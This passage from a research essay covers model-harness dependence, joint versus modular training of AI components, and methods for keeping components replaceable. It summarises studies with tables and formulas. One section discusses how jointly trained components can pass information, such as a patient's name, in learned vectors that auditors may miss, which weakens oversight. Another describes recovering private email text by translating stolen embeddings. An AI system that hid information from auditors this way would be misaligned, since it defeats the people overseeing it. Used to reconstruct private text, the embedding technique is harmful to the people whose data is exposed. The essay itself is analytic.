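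Fit can also affect cost. On the 45 hard tasks in Liu and Han's study, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost about a third more in OpenCode. Quasi-rent is net of running costs, so a model can be specific to a harness even if it completes the same number of tasks in every harness. Some differences between harnesses are unrelated to fit. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that three harnesses differed by at most 8 points in the tasks they completed, but by a factor of about 40 in the tokens they used per completed task. That ratio was almost the same for both models tested, so it reflects the harnesses rather than their fit with a model. The harnesses also counted tokens in different ways.

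### Changing the tools after training

Comparing finished models can't show how a fit between a model and its software arose. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) controlled the training themselves. They used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning with one set of 13 tools, then tested them with tools that did the same things under different names.

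The mild change renamed every tool and input. The stronger one also merged the 13 tools into 5, each with an extra input to select the action. A model that had learned to write `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` now had to write `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new tools, but the models often wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, using a tool that existed in neither version.

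How much the models lost depended on the harness used in training. Kim and colleagues trained one group of models with only one-line descriptions of the tools. A second group also received a list of the tools usable at each step, and a third received both the list and longer explanations. The figures below are for the larger model, with 7 billion weights, under the more effective of their two training methods.

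| Harness during training | Loss after the stronger change | Malformed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 47.8 points | 81.2% |
| Also a list of usable tools | 45.2 points | 75.1% |
| Also long explanations | 17.3 points | 4.3% |

A model that gets long explanations probably learns to read them, whereas one that gets a single line can memorise the names. In the worst case, under the other training method, training reduced the share of tasks the model completed with the new tools from 13.5% to 2.7%.

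In the same study, adding a more informative harness after training with the basic one worked much less well than having it in place from the start, with gaps of 20.7 and 22.5 points for the larger model under one training method. Further training, at a fifth of the original amount, raised the smaller model from 67.6% to 75.9% in the most informative harness, compared with about 82% for a model trained in it throughout. With the middle harness, the same amount of further training closed only about a sixth of the gap.

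### Ceiling and mismatch

In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) made an even smaller change, with a worse result. They trained a 2-billion-weight model to use simple web pages. At each step the harness sent it labelled fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page, and the available actions. After training, they reversed the order of the fields and changed nothing else, so the best action in every situation stayed the same. The model's first choice changed in about half of the situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. But presenting the available actions as a list did no harm.

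The tasks were small enough for Mu and colleagues to calculate the best possible behaviour exactly. This let them split a model's performance into two parts. Let $J(\theta, h)$ be the return of a model with weights $\theta$ in harness $h$, meaning its success minus a penalty for straying from a fixed reference model. Then

$$J(\theta, h) = C(h) - M(\theta, h)$$

The ceiling $C(h)$ is the highest return that any model could get in the harness. The mismatch $M(\theta, h)$ is what this model loses by acting differently from the best one:

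$$M(\theta, h) = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi^*_h\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*_h$ are the probabilities that the model and the best policy give to each action, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The average is over the situations the model reaches. $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later steps. When Mu and colleagues reversed the fields, the ceiling stayed at 0.438 and the mismatch rose from 0.015 to 0.484, so the return fell from 0.423 to −0.046.

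Replacing a harness can change both parts, but training a model in a given harness changes only the mismatch. Suppose a model with weights $\theta_0$ has learned in harness 1 and does worse in harness 2. After further training in harness 2, its weights are $\theta_1$. It then does better than the original pair exactly when

$$M(\theta_1, h_2) < C(h_2) - C(h_1) + M(\theta_0, h_1)$$

If the new harness raises the performance ceiling by 0.05 and the old mismatch was 0.015, the model performs better than it did with the old harness once its new mismatch is below 0.065. If the new ceiling is below the model's performance with the old harness, no amount of training will bring it back to that level.

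Mu and colleagues tested this on nine swaps that initially made a model worse. After further training, all seven models whose new harness had a higher ceiling did better than they had in the old one. The two whose new harness had a lower ceiling gained nothing. The size of the initial drop barely predicted the eventual gain, with a rank correlation of 0.17 over eight of the swaps. A prediction based on the ceilings and on how well models trained from the start in each harness had done reached 0.95. The drop right after a swap is a poor measure of specificity for a harness, as it was for the animal encoder with an easily trained adapter.

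A model's fit to one harness shows only in how its mismatch differs between harnesses, compared with the same difference for other models. The mismatch alone is not the interaction residual, because a weak model has a large mismatch in every harness without being tied to any of them.

### When the model moves on and the harness does not

In these experiments the harness changed while the model stayed the same. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) looked at the reverse in *JoMoHa*. They trained one model to write harnesses and another to do the ALFWorld tasks inside them, first in alternating phases. The pair's score rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first phase, then fell with each later phase, to 31.5%.

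To find out why, they combined one saved harness with two versions of the task model, from before and after a later phase of training. They also ran both versions without the harness.

| Task model | Without the saved harness | With the saved harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |

The same harness lowered the later model's score by 17 points and the earlier model's by only 4. The 13-point difference is the loss of fit, but it is the smaller part of the decline. The later model had lost 34.5 points even with the harness removed, so most of the damage was to the model itself. Wu and colleagues suspect that bad guidance from mismatched harnesses had spoiled the model's training, but this comparison can't establish that.

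In one of the failures, the harness interfered with a task in which the model had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a programming error, the saved harness did not detect that the sponge was clean and kept sending the model back to clean it. The later version of the model repeated this step until it reached the limit of 50 turns, although it could do the task in 14 turns without the harness. The earlier version completed the task despite the same error. Removing the harness, or correcting a line or two of its code, would have fixed this particular failure with very little effort.

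Wu and colleagues reached 97.0% when they trained both models together, with measures to keep them in step, and 89.5% when they trained the task model alone. So a system can gain from joint training but also become fragile if one component keeps changing without the other.

### Narrow and broad training

The experiments with large losses all involved small models trained for a narrow purpose, while models such as Claude Opus 5.5 moved easily to other software. This might be because narrow training ties a model to its software, or because small models are worse at following unfamiliar instructions. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) provides the best test because it compares fine-tuned models with their base models, which are the same size.

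Two of their fine-tuned models had learned from trajectories collected in OpenHands. One, from the company Nebius, completed 49.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. This is the loss of 29 points that other papers cite. But its base model also lost 11 points on the same move, which leaves about 18 that the fine-tuning added. The gain from fine-tuning in each harness gives a clearer picture:

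| Harness | Base model | Nebius model | Gain | Base model | SWE-Lego model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (used in training) | 25.2 | 49.7 | +24.5 | 29.0 | 52.6 | +23.6 |
| Claude Code | 26.8 | 46.0 | +19.2 | 23.2 | 44.2 | +21.0 |
| OpenCode | 27.6 | 35.8 | +8.2 | 18.4 | 8.4 | −10.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0 | 20.4 | +6.4 | 8.0 | 37.6 | +29.6 |

If the fine-tuning is the investment, these gains indicate how specific it is to OpenHands. The Nebius model kept about four fifths of its gain in Claude Code, a third in OpenCode, and a quarter in mini-SWE-agent. It still outperformed its base model in every harness, so the investment lost only part of its value. SWE-Lego, the other model, gained even more in mini-SWE-agent than in the harness it was trained in, which is hard to reconcile with a general tie to OpenHands. The table calls for some caution because several of the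 OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, not new runs.

SWE-Lego collapsed in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. A short program that translated the calls might recover much of the loss, though Thangarajah and colleagues don't report trying one. They did repair a similar failure in two other models, which could not run in Claude Code because it required longer texts than they had been trained to handle. After an adjustment to the models' text length, one of them, Nex-N1, scored 50.8% in Claude Code, about the same as the 50.5% reported for it in OpenHands. Without the adjustment, Nex-N1 would have appeared entirely specific to OpenHands.

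Other losses seem to involve more than format. Thangarajah and colleagues think that models learn a harness's way of planning, such as how to divide up the work and when to stop exploring. To test this, they fine-tuned a model with 30 billion weights on 576 successful trajectories from Claude Code, each of which began with a written plan. The model improved by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Because it improved in all three, they conclude that it learned a general planning skill. That may be right, but between 60% and 85% of the gain disappeared outside the training harness. Switching to a newer release of Claude Code caused no loss.

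Narrow training thus seems to create a tie that the base model lacks, and model size alone can't explain it. The evidence is mixed on the other half of the hypothesis, that broad training makes the tie weak. Yao and colleagues found that better models varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and the spread of its scores. Claude Opus 5.5 varied by only 2 points in Liu and Han's larger set, but a model that completes 95% of the tasks has little room to show a difference. On the harder tasks used by Li and colleagues, where no pairing completed more than about 60%, Claude Opus 5 varied by 27 points between harnesses. Varied training doesn't guarantee a weak tie either, since Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in many formats but scored only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

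None of these studies controlled which harnesses the commercial developers had used in training, and strong models are usually both larger and more broadly trained. A better test would be to fine-tune copies of one base model, some in a single harness and others in several, and compare their interaction residuals in harnesses that none of them were trained in.

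## Do systems trained as a whole outperform systems assembled from separate services?

Dependence between components is a drawback, so developers have a reason to accept it only if joint training improves the whole system. In 2019, Eric Drexler and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed about how large that improvement would be. Later experiments partly support both of them. Training one model on many tasks has often brought large gains, but these come mostly from shared knowledge. Where components exchange text, fitting them to each other has usually improved results by a few percent or less.

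### The 2019 dispute

Drexler set out the AI services model in a report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), when many people pictured advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. Each service would focus on a task such as translation or algorithm design, and some would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover whatever people wanted done.

Drexler expected broad capability to come from combining well-focused competencies, some of which could be chains of steps trained end to end. One objection was that end-to-end training, which adjusts everything between the raw input and the final output for one objective, had been beating hand-built pipelines. Drexler answered that this evidence came from narrow systems, whose steps form a chain. He argued that broad capability involves many different inputs and outputs, so there is no single pair of ends to train between, and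 that skills like organic synthesis and ancient Greek need few direct links to each other. He thought well-focused competencies would be easier to train and more robust, and that using one component in several contexts would itself transfer learning between tasks.

Shah replied that on any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size, an opaque, well-integrated system would outperform a transparent, modular collection of services. Shah limited this claim to task performance and agreed that the structured system would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Moving from modular designs to end-to-end deep learning had already led to large gains in computer vision, language processing and robotics. Shah also pointed to academics who make big contributions by carrying ideas from one field to another, which suggests that skills from one area are more useful in distant areas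 than Drexler thought. People break large tasks into parts, but perhaps only because human brains are limited. Shah expected services to come first and integrated systems to gradually replace them.

The two positions were closer than they sound. Drexler allowed that services might exchange opaque vectors, and that developers might jointly fine-tune services that often work together. A commenter then asked why the choice had to be all or nothing. If a language model supplies representations to several text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator, each of them could send gradients back to the language model to improve the shared representation. Developers could train some groups of services end to end this way and leave the rest separate, so there is a spectrum from modular to end-to-end services. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the shared representation to become harder for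 people to interpret as the services adapted to each other.

### Separating fit from other gains

A jointly trained system can outperform a separately trained one for reasons other than how well its components fit together. Its components may have had more training, or training on data closer to the final task. Learning one task may also help a model with another. Schilling's synergistic specificity is only the gain from fit, which is what remains after subtracting these other effects.

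Moving a component to a new partner can separate the two. Let $c$ be a component before joint training and $c^*$ the same component afterwards. Let $p$ be the partner it trained with, and $q$ a partner it has never met. If $V$ is the performance of a pair, then

$$\text{fit} = \bigl[V(c^*,p) - V(c,p)\bigr] - \bigl[V(c^*,q) - V(c,q)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the total gain, and the second is the part that remains when the component is paired with a different partner. A fair comparison should also give both systems the same amount of computing, since an extra day of training might have improved the separate components just as much. Hardly any experiments both separate these two quantities and match the computing.

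### Retrievers and language models

A retriever searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to a language model's prompt. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) explains that developers can train the two independently, one after the other, or jointly. Irrelevant passages may easily worsen the answers of a language model that has never trained with a retriever. Joint training can correct this, but it takes a lot of computing because developers must also update the search index when the retriever changes.

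The usual way to train the two jointly treats the choice of passage as a probability. For a question $x$, a correct answer $y$ and passages $d$,

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_d p_R(d \mid x)\; p_G(y \mid x, d)$$

where $p_R$ comes from the retriever and $p_G$ from the language model. If the retriever turns a score $r_d$ for each passage into probabilities in the standard way (a softmax), then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial r_d} = p_R(d \mid x)\left[\frac{p_G(y \mid x, d)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

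Joint training raises the retriever's score for a passage if the language model it is trained with is more likely to answer correctly with that passage than with the average passage. The retriever can therefore learn which passages help that particular model, as well as which are relevant.

In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) compared joint and independent training in four systems, built from two retrievers and two language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For the independent version, they trained the retriever on labels that identified the relevant passages, trained the language model with passages from the original retriever, and only then combined the two. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over the four systems, and the training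 time in hours.

| Training | HotPotQA | Hours | PopQA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Independent | 29.3 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 3.2 |
| Language model first, then retriever | 30.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 9.4 |
| Joint, first method | 29.1 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 7.9 |
| Joint, second method | 29.5 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 8.0 |

Joint training gained at most one percentage point over components trained separately. The comparison did not match computing, which favoured joint training because it ran for roughly twice as long. Its practical advantage was that it needed no labels. The jointly trained retrievers also found relevant passages more often, by 2 to 3 points, but this barely improved the answers. The gain was probably small because the retriever passes on ordinary text, so the two components do not depend on a shared set of learned coordinates, as the encoder and classifier do.

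Search agents depend more heavily on retrieval because each result affects the next query. *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent together with a ranker, a second language model that picks 5 passages from the 50 a fixed retriever supplies. The jointly trained pair scored 0.568 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers, 6.6% better than an earlier system, Search-R1. But Search-R1 has no ranker, so this figure includes the benefit of adding one. The gain was 2.7% over a system whose ranker had already learned to judge relevance and stayed frozen while the agent trained.

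Even that comparison gave the joint ranker extra training. Zeng and colleagues rewarded it both for putting passages that contained the answer near the top and for the agent's final answer, and they tried removing each reward in turn:

| Ranker | Score |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.553 |
| Trained on both rewards | 0.568 |
| Trained on the passage reward only | 0.560 |
| Trained on the final-answer reward only | 0.552 |
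| Both rewards, with one model as agent and ranker | 0.559 |

About half of the gain remained when the ranker got no credit for the agent's success. The shared objective on its own did no better than a frozen ranker, perhaps because it is hard to tell from the final answer which of several searches went wrong. Merging the agent and ranker into one model did worse than keeping them separate, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to conflicting gradients. The most integrated design was therefore not the best, although the differences are small and some may be noise.

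The formula for fit requires testing a component with a partner it was not trained with. In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from E5, a general-purpose retriever, and trained a retriever and a search agent in alternation. They then tested the new retriever with two agents built by other teams. The scores are percentages of exact matches, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Search agent | With E5 | With the new retriever | Gain |
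|---|---|---|---|
| Its training partner | 41.7 | 45.0 | +3.3 |
| R1-Searcher | 41.7 | 43.6 | +2.0 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 37.2 | 39.4 | +2.3 |

The retriever gained 3.3 points with its own partner agent and an average of 2.1 with the other agents, so about 1.1 points came from its fit with the partner, and roughly two thirds of the gain carried over to the others. The split is approximate because the agents differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of the investment was not specific to the partner.

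The agent's improvement looks no more specific to its partner. The second agent, which had trained with the improved retriever, beat the first by about 2 points whether both used that retriever or E5. But the first agent's queries had helped train the improved retriever, so the retriever may also suit the first agent, and the comparison could understate how closely the second agent fits it. A third round of alternating training brought no further gain.

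*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation via Joint Training* (2025) reports a larger gain in software testing. When a model wrote checks for programs, a jointly trained retriever improved accuracy by 8.28% over a pre-trained one. The comparison does not show how much of that gain came from the retriever's fit with the model and how much came from other things it learned during joint training.

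### Images and text in one model

Developers often build a model that understands images by training a vision encoder and a language model separately, then connecting them. A "native" model learns from images and text together from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares two native designs by training 457 models. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the image before the language layers receive it. In early fusion, one network processes both image patches and pieces of text.

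They gave both designs the same amount of computing, $C$, counting about six operations per weight for each token and including the encoder's share. In both designs, loss was roughly proportional to $C^{-0.049}$, so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. Early fusion was slightly better for small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Early fusion also used less memory and trained faster.

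This result compares architectures rather than joint and separate training, because Shukor and colleagues trained every part of both designs jointly from scratch. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to comparing joint and separate training. It started some models from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, and others from random weights. The models with random starting weights caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens of mixed images and text. They might need up to a trillion tokens to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix images and text.

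Which approach is cheaper depends on whether the cost of training the language model counts. Shukor and colleagues suggest that native training could be more efficient, which seems right if one developer has to pay for everything. But if the language model already exists, its cost is sunk, and reusing it saves between 100 billion and a trillion tokens of training. The experiment gives little sign that starting with a separately trained language model permanently limits performance. However, the whole model was then trained together, so the experiment tested sequential training rather than the combination of two finished components.

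They also tried models containing eight sub-networks, called experts, with a router that sends each token to one of them. These outperformed ordinary models that needed the same amount of compute to run. When the researchers reserved some experts for images and others for text, the models did worse than when the router learned its own assignments. The learned experts still specialised in images or text, mainly in the first and last layers. Specialised parts were useful, as Drexler would expect, but the division of work learned in training outperformed the one the designers chose, which is closer to Shah's view. The experts also aren't services in Drexler's sense, since each developed alongside the others and the router.

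### Driving

Engineers have argued about modular and end-to-end designs for self-driving cars since at least 1989, when a small neural network called ALVINN steered a vehicle directly from camera images. A modular system has separate components for perception, predicting what other road users will do, planning a path, and controlling the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that when engineers develop these components separately, the perception component may improve on a detection score that has little to do with planning, and the prediction component may produce forecasts that the planner can't use. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, adds that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label, leaving out surroundings that the planner may need. An adapter between the detector and the planner can't restore that missing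 information.

UniAD, a well-known system from 2023, combines all these components in one network trained to improve the final plan. The components pass learned vectors to one another instead of boxes and labels. But *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD's developers had tested it only in open loop, by comparing its plans with recorded driving. In a closed-loop test, the car's own actions change what happens next, so small errors can build up.

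The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests matters for judging the gains. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) cites earlier work in which more training data steadily improved open-loop results, while closed-loop driving stopped improving. In its own experiments, compressing what perception passed to the planner made closed-loop driving much more robust. A planner can evidently do better with less information from perception, even when both are trained together, possibly because it has fewer irrelevant details to learn from.

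Other driving experiments report clearer gains from joint training, but of a different kind. *DriveRX* (2025) trained the same 8-billion-weight base model to answer four kinds of questions about driving scenes, either on each kind separately or on all four together, with a similar amount of data. A language model graded the answers.

| Training | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
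| Separate | 24.7 | 46.6 | 76.1 | 55.2 |
| Joint | 32.9 | 52.2 | 78.6 | 62.0 |

Similarly, *UniLION* (2025) found that training one network both to detect objects and to map the road raised its mapping score from 68.3% to 71.7%. In these experiments, one set of weights learned several tasks, and learning each task probably helped with the others. That supports Shah's view that broad training helps, but broad training doesn't make a component depend on a particular partner. A company could sell the broadly trained model as a service, and customers could combine it with any other components they liked.

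*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a general move towards jointly trained driving systems, with recent successes in closed loop as well. Many of these systems keep recognisable components, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* still counts them as end-to-end because their training centres on the final driving behaviour. They fall close to the middle of the commenter's spectrum. The gain from joint training is harder to judge, because Kapse finds a lack of thorough studies that compare the approaches directly.

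### Systems with many components

A compound AI system combines language models with components such as search tools and code interpreters. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi et al., 2025) explains that ordinary gradient training can't improve such a system as a whole, because gradients don't pass through many of its components. For example, a search engine returns documents but doesn't provide the derivatives that gradient training needs.

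Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, found a way around this. They point out that components can each be well tuned and still work badly together, since an earlier component can't tell what its successors will find useful. Their method trains a separate reward function $r_k$ for each component $k$. The aim is that for any two outputs $y^+$ and $y^-$ the component might produce from the same input $x_k$,

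$$r_k(x_k, y^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^-]$$

where $R$ is the quality of the system's final result. To estimate the right-hand side, they run the later components on both outputs. They then improve one component at a time, by changing its prompt, its weights or the choice of model, and keep the change only if the whole system does better on a validation set.

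They tested this on five systems. "Best rival" in the table means the highest score among the other optimisation methods they tried.

| Task | One language model | Assembled system, not optimised | Best rival | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 20.2 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 54.1 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 0.0 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 21.6 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
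| Writing code | 35.5 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas improves on the best baseline by an average of 11.92%. Against the highest competing score in each row, including that of the unoptimised system, the improvement is about 10.6%. They gave Optimas and two of its main rivals a similar number of full-system runs, 700 to 800 on average. The rivals also tune compound systems, so the gap shows which optimiser works better, but not how much a system gains over components that engineers have tuned well separately.

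The gain over the assembled system before any tuning is larger, up to 49% on multi-step questions, but it includes ordinary improvements to each component. Part of the gain also comes from fitting the scoring rule. The score penalises extra words, so the reward function for the answer-writing component learned to favour short outputs on the multi-step questions. That component could have learned to write short answers without being trained jointly with the others.

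Optimas relies on components' outputs and final scores, without passing gradients between components. Separate companies could therefore, in principle, use such a method to adapt their services to each other. This means that systems assembled from services can get some of the benefit of joint optimisation without becoming one network.

### Harder to inspect and test

Drexler saw safety advantages in services that people can control from outside. Even if nobody understands how a component works, its developers can limit the information it receives and the task it performs. Shah argued that integration would remove these advantages. Once services have adapted to each other's vectors, it is harder to know what information a service lacks and to notice malicious behaviour.

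An auditor can read the passages that a retriever sends to a language model and check that none contains a patient's name. If the retriever sends 512 numbers instead, the name could be encoded in them in a way that only the receiving model can use. The auditor would need to train another network to look for it, and might still miss it.

Joint training also makes it harder to test a component alone. Suppose a car's perception component reports every distance as 10% too short, and its planner has learned to allow for this. To brake 40 metres from an obstacle, the planner starts braking when the reported distance is 36 metres. The two components work correctly together, although the perception component would fail a test on its own. Replacing it with an accurate one would make the car less safe, because the car would start braking 4 metres too late.

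Something similar can happen with retrieval. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) compared several end-to-end methods and found that, on two datasets, one of them produced better retrievers but worse answers than a simpler method. The cause may not have been compensation, as in the braking example, but choosing by retrieval scores alone would have meant choosing the system with worse answers.

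Kapse considers ease of diagnosis one of the main strengths of modular driving systems. A misread traffic light can still lead to a bad plan and a collision, but engineers can find out afterwards which component misread it. Some jointly trained systems keep part of this benefit because they still output the objects they detect and the movements they predict. However, if the planner works from the vectors these outputs are computed from, the outputs are only partial evidence of what it used.

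### The two forecasts in 2026

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general picture still matched reality well, but language models had turned out very different from what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one general model could provide many of them. He accepted that this considerably weakened his argument that a single general agent would only hide the complexity of many separate functions. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. But he noted that developers still specialise general models through fine-tuning and prompts, and combine them with other models and tools, and he thought that the models' generality makes them easier to specialise.

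So far, Shah's forecast has been more accurate than Drexler's about the model itself. Developers found a single objective, predicting the next token, that covers translation, programming and answering questions. Drexler had doubted this kind of broad end-to-end training. Models such as Claude Opus 5.5 can read a bug report, find the fault and write the repair, whereas a collection of narrow services would have needed a component for each step.

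Drexler's forecast has been more accurate about the connections between models and outside software. The same models work with search engines, command lines and harnesses from other companies, mostly by exchanging text with them. In the retrieval experiments, fitting both sides of such a connection to each other improved scores by about 3% at most. Harness-aware training can tie a model more closely to its harness, but mainly when the model's training is narrow.

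Shah's claim is hard to refute because it applies only with "enough" computing, data and model size. Whenever a modular system wins, one can answer that the integrated one was too small. The retrieval experiments used models with at most about 8 billion weights, far too few to settle the matter, so they only hint at the trend. Zeng and colleagues found that the gain from joint training over a frozen ranker barely grew with the size of the agent, from 2.4% with 3 billion weights to 2.7% with 7 billion.

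Tools built around a general model also do not fulfill all of Drexler's prediction. One critic argued in 2023 that millions of copies of GPT-4 were not millions of different AIs, because they shared the same memories and largely the same values. On this view, the world would resemble Drexler's forecast only if different companies owned many differently fine-tuned versions of the largest models. Companies such as Nebius fine-tune smaller models for particular tasks, but a harness that can call either Claude or GPT still relies on one of two very general systems, each trained as a whole by one company.

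## Can components be trained to stay replaceable?

Developers can make components easier to replace, often without making them work much worse with their original partners. They can translate between components after training, train a new component to work with old partners, vary the partners during training, or restrict what the components exchange. None of these methods removes dependence entirely, and most replace dependence on a partner with dependence on a shared standard.

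### Translating after training

An adapter of the kind used in stitching fits only one pair of networks. If 20 laboratories make encoders and 20 others make classifiers, connecting any encoder to any classifier could take 400 adapters. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoided this by describing each input in a way that doesn't depend on a network's axes. They chose a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, and replaced the encoder's output with a list of its similarities to the anchors:

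$$r(x) = \bigl(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_2}),\ \dots\bigr)$$

Here $e_x$ is the encoder's output for the input $x$, $e_{a_1}$ is its output for the first anchor, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two.

An encoder A might represent a photograph as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (4, 3). The cosines between the photograph and the anchors are then 0.6 and 0.96. If encoder B has learned the same arrangement, but turned by 90 degrees and doubled in size, it represents the photograph as (−8, 6) and the anchors as (0, 2) and (−6, 8). The cosines are still 0.6 and 0.96, so a classifier trained on these lists of cosines works with either encoder, without training an adapter.

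Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the vectors leaves their cosines unchanged, but stretching them more in one direction than another does not. If the encoders differed by the matrix $R$ from the small linear networks, the photograph would become (10, 7) and the first anchor (2, 1), and their cosine would be 0.99 instead of 0.6. The method therefore works only to the extent that separately trained networks differ by rotation, reflection and rescaling alone.

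Using relative representations lowered the scores of intact networks only slightly. The score on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, fell from 68.9 to 66.7, and scores on three easier image sets fell by 0.15 or less. Swapping encoders lowered scores more. On ImageNet, a classifier trained with one vision transformer scored 81.9 with that encoder and 62.2 with another. In the worst pairing, the score fell from 78.9 to 30.8. Moschella and colleagues also trained a classifier on English product reviews and then paired it with a Spanish encoder, using reviews and their machine translations as matching anchors. It scored 82.8 on Spanish reviews, compared with 90.1 on English ones.

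Matching anchors are not always available. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between text encoders without any. A text embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder assigns to a whole passage, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. Vec2vec takes embeddings of one set of texts from one encoder and embeddings of different texts from another, and learns to map both into a common space and out again. It is trained under three main constraints: a second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, translating there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the distances between passages.

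On text from the same source as the training data, the translated embedding was closest to the correct target among 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoders. On medical records, the figure was 1% to 60% for encoders built on different base models. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or exceeded vec2vec with a single linear map, using 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million and an ordinary processor. It groups each encoder's embeddings into clusters, pairs the clusters that have similar positions relative to the others, then fits and refines a rotation. The success of such a simple map is further evidence that these encoders differ mostly in their coordinates.

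Easy translation weakens the accidental protection that incompatible coordinates give the owner of an embedding database. Someone who steals embeddings from an unknown encoder can translate them into the coordinates of a known one and reconstruct part of the text. For some pairs of encoders, Jha and colleagues recovered information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails.

### Upgrading a search index

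Translation has been tested in search, where a company embeds all its documents once and stores the results in an index. The index works only with the encoder that produced it, so switching to a better encoder normally means processing every document again. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposed translating the new encoder's queries into the old encoder's space instead, and reported 95–99% of the recall of a full re-encoding with less than a hundredth of the computation. Recall is the share of relevant documents that appear among the top results.

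*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong comparison, because the company could keep its old encoder. In one typical upgrade, recall rose from 0.834 with the old encoder to 0.881 with the new one, so an adapter would have to retain 94.7% of the new encoder's recall to match the old system. A rotation retained 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of adapter retained 64%. Across the paper's tests, adapters beat the old encoder only when both encoders were language models from the same family, and the margin was too small to count as an improvement.

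Translation did better in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (Ricci, Biondi and Pernici, 2026), which tested encoders for both images and text. Rotating the new encoder's queries beat the old system in 45 of 90 tests, and blending them with the old encoder's queries did so in 85. This is probably partly because some of these upgrades were much larger. In one test, the old encoder found the right caption for 40.6% of images and the new one for 69.3%, so an adapter had to retain only 59% of the new encoder's score to match the old one. Rotation reached 42.8% and blending 51.0%, both still far below full re-encoding. Blending also requires the company to run both encoders on every query.

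A company that keeps its documents can always re-encode them, so the index's specificity can't exceed that cost. Zhao and colleagues show how to spread the cost over time. The old index picks $k$ candidates for each query, and the new encoder processes any it hasn't seen and re-ranks them. In the upgrade above, this brought recall within 0.003 of the new encoder's after processing 26.4% of the documents. With $N$ documents, the expected share that the first $m$ queries require is at most

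$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

The company still has to process the rest before it can retire the old index. But as Ricci and colleagues point out, privacy rules or storage limits sometimes mean the originals are gone. Translation may then be the only way to use a new encoder with the old embeddings.

### Training new components to work with old partners

Instead of translating afterwards, a developer can train the new encoder to keep the old coordinates. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, did this by adding a second term to the loss:

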